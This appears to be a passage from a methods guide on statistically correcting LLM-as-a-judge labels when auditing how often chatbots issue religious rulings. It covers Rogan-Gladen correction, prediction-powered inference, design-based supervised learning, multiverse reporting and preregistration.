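Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language models that grade other models:

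θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For C, this is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50, and for D it is 0.275 / 0.55 = 0.50. The false gap disappears.

The correction works only if the auditor measures the coder's errors separately for each chatbot. If she pooled equal numbers of human-coded answers from C and D, she would get a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.925. Applying these to both chatbots would give corrected rates of 63 and 37 percent. The false gap would grow from 17.5 to 26 points, because the formula divides it by the pooled value of sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.675.

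Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined this problem in simulations and with real data. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. In one simulation, *J* was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, and comparing them with a shared correction was less accurate than comparing their raw labels. In the real data, Gemma 4 31B judged two smaller models' answers to biology questions, with a *J* of 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Here, a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system before trusting any comparison.

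When rulings are rare, a small error in the coder's estimated specificity can make the corrected rate negative, which is impossible for a true rate. Suppose a chatbot rules in only 2 percent of its answers, and the coder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The observed rate is 6.7 percent, mostly from answers wrongly coded as rulings. If the auditor estimates the specificity as 0.93 from a small human-coded sample, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of the four corrected rates for one dataset were negative, with specificity estimated from three labels.

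The formula also can't recover cases if the coder flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected rate was no higher than zero. The same paper warns against measuring sensitivity in one unit and the observed rate in another. An auditor who knows how often a model finds ruling *clauses* can't use that figure to correct the share of *answers* that contain a ruling, because an answer with three ruling clauses gives the model three chances to find one.

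The auditor also has to account for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by repeating the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the papers under review and new values for sensitivity and specificity. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. But this method still assumes that the model's error rates are the same across all the material, which is false for C and D.

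### Combining human and automated labels

The auditor can also start from the human labels and use the model's labels only to improve on them. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. In the version that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, the estimate is

*H* + λ(*M*all − *M*sample)

*H* is the ruling rate that people find in a random sample of answers, *M*sample is the model's rate in that sample, and *M*all is the model's rate in the whole audit. λ determines how much weight the model's labels get, and is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

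Suppose people code 100 of D's 1,000 answers and find 46 rulings. The model labels 30 percent of those 100 answers as rulings, but 32.5 percent of all 1,000, so the sample seems to contain slightly fewer rulings than D's answers overall. With λ = 1, the estimate is 46 + (32.5 − 30) = 48.5 percent. With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the model and reports 46 percent. The model misses many of D's rulings, but it does so both in the sample and in the other answers, so the error largely cancels out.

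Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced, corrects individual labels so that the auditor can use them in further analyses. In its simplest form, an answer that nobody has checked keeps the model's label, 1 for a ruling and 0 for anything else. For an answer that a person has coded, the corrected value is

model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of human coding

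If people code one answer in ten, each error they find counts as ten. A ruling the model missed gets the value 0 + 1/0.1 = 10, and a false ruling gets 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. These values make no sense for a single answer, but their average over all 1,000 answers is again 48.5 percent. The auditor could then test, for example, whether D rules more often when the user says he is a Latter-day Saint. The method works however biased the model is, as long as the auditor knows each answer's probability of being coded by a person and none of these probabilities is zero.

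The table shows approximate 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, for the invented chatbots. It assumes that each chatbot gave 1,000 answers and that people have coded 100 of them.

| Method | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±10 | ±10 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8 | ±15 |
| PPI++ | ±6 | ±8 |

For D, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. PPI++ gives a more precise one, but the 1,000 automated labels narrow D's margin of error by only about two points. Even with PPI++, the margin of error for the difference between C and D is about ten points, so an auditor would miss a true gap of ten points about half the time.

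Baumann and colleagues found the same drawback in their tests. When they mixed human and model labels without correction, they found false differences for 30 to 38 percent of the hypotheses that had no real one. Design-based supervised learning and a related method sharply reduced this rate, and the related method reached the intended 5 percent with 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed or reversed a larger share of the real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than the uncorrected mixture. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20 percent.

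Correcting the labels is still worthwhile despite these missed effects, because an uncorrected analysis treats every automated label as true and so looks more precise than it is. An auditor who wants to detect small differences needs more human coding.

These methods bring the automated result closer to what the human coders would have found by following the codebook, but they can't determine how the codebook should classify hybrids. For the 100 answers each from A and B, a perfect correction would put the share of rulings at 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B if the reference labels count hybrids as rulings, and at 20 and 35 percent if they count them as attributions.

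### Reporting every defensible result

Since no correction can settle which rule to use, Baumann and colleagues suggest multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the results of every reasonable choice instead of just one. They mean choices of model and prompt, but the approach also works for coding rules. For A and B, the report might contain this table.

| Treatment of hybrids | A's ruling rate | B's ruling rate | Higher rate |
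|---|---|---|---|
| Any ruling decides | 60% | 40% | A |
| The last commitment decides | 60% | 40% | A |
| The larger part decides | 20% | 35% | B |
| Disputed hybrids dropped | 33% | 37% | B |

The ranking depends entirely on the hybrids. The auditor shouldn't settle it by counting the rows that support each result. The first two rows agree only because all the hybrids here end in a ruling, and she could add rows to either side by inventing variants of a rule.

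A real audit would involve more choices. Three rules for hybrids, two automated coders and two ways of handling disputed labels would give twelve results. An auditor who keeps clause records can calculate most of them with almost no extra work. She should leave out rules that nobody would defend, such as counting every answer that mentions the Nicene Creed as a ruling, because they widen the range of results without adding useful information.

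Sometimes a coding decision changes the size of an estimated effect but not its direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyzes a study of a treatment's effect on students' argumentative writing in science, scoring the essays with each of eight language models. The estimated effect ranges from 0.11 to 0.22 depending on the model, so its size is uncertain by a factor of two.

In an even harder test of his findings on accommodation, Timoneda gave every refusal whichever extreme score would most weaken the result. For example, he scored DeepSeek's refusals to supporters of Catalan independence as if they were all arguments for Spanish unity. The effect remained for GPT on abortion and for both GPT and DeepSeek on Catalan independence, so no way of scoring refusals could remove it in those three cases.

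### Registering the codebook in advance

An auditor who reports many results can still decide afterward which one to put in the headline. Preregistration prevents this because she publishes her choices, with a date, before collecting the answers. For a membership audit, the registration should include the full codebook, the rule that defines the headline ruling rate, the automated coder and its prompt, how many answers from each chatbot humans will code, and how disputed labels will be treated. She should develop all of this on pilot answers that she then leaves out of the audit.

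Timoneda registered his systems, topics, scripts and scoring instructions on July 2, 2026. One of the registered instructions, to score each answer without the surrounding conversation, was bad. He added his rule for one-word answers at the analysis stage, kept the original scores, and reported the results before and after applying it. This is a reasonable way to depart from a plan, because readers can see what the new rule changed and judge whether it fixed a real problem or was just convenient for him.

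An auditor can have a model code existing answers under dozens of prompts in an afternoon, choose the prompt that gives the result she wants, and only then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration can't prevent this kind of search. The remedy in its title is to register the analysis for the next model, since nobody can try out prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet. Similarly, an auditor of chatbots can register her codebook now and apply it to answers from versions released later.

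### Whether readers get an answer

The obvious objection to multiverse reporting is that people read an audit to find out which chatbot rules more often, and they can't learn that from a table with A ahead in two rows and B ahead in the other two. The table may even make things worse, because A's developer can quote the 20 percent and B's developer the 40, and both will be citing the study accurately.

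B more often gives a plain ruling, and A more often rules at some point in its answer. Both statements are true, and neither depends on a rule for hybrids, so the objection is mistaken about what is missing from the comparison of A and B. "Rules more often" could mean either, so a single number would measure one while many readers thought it measured the other.

The objection is right that someone has to choose a headline, and the auditor is in a better position to do it than her readers. She can base the choice on the audit's purpose. If she wants to know whether chatbots act as arbiters of religious truth, a ruling counts even when it follows a balanced survey of views, so the headline figures are 60 and 40 percent. If she registers that choice in advance and prints the other results below the headline, A's developer can't accuse her of picking the rule that made B look better, or present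 the 20 percent as the study's finding.

An audit's purpose doesn't help the auditor choose between results that differ for reasons unrelated to the audit's question. Suppose two automated coders apply the same rule and match the human labels equally well, but rank the chatbots differently. The auditor has no principled reason to prefer either ranking. She can pay for more human coding or report that the audit found no reliable difference.
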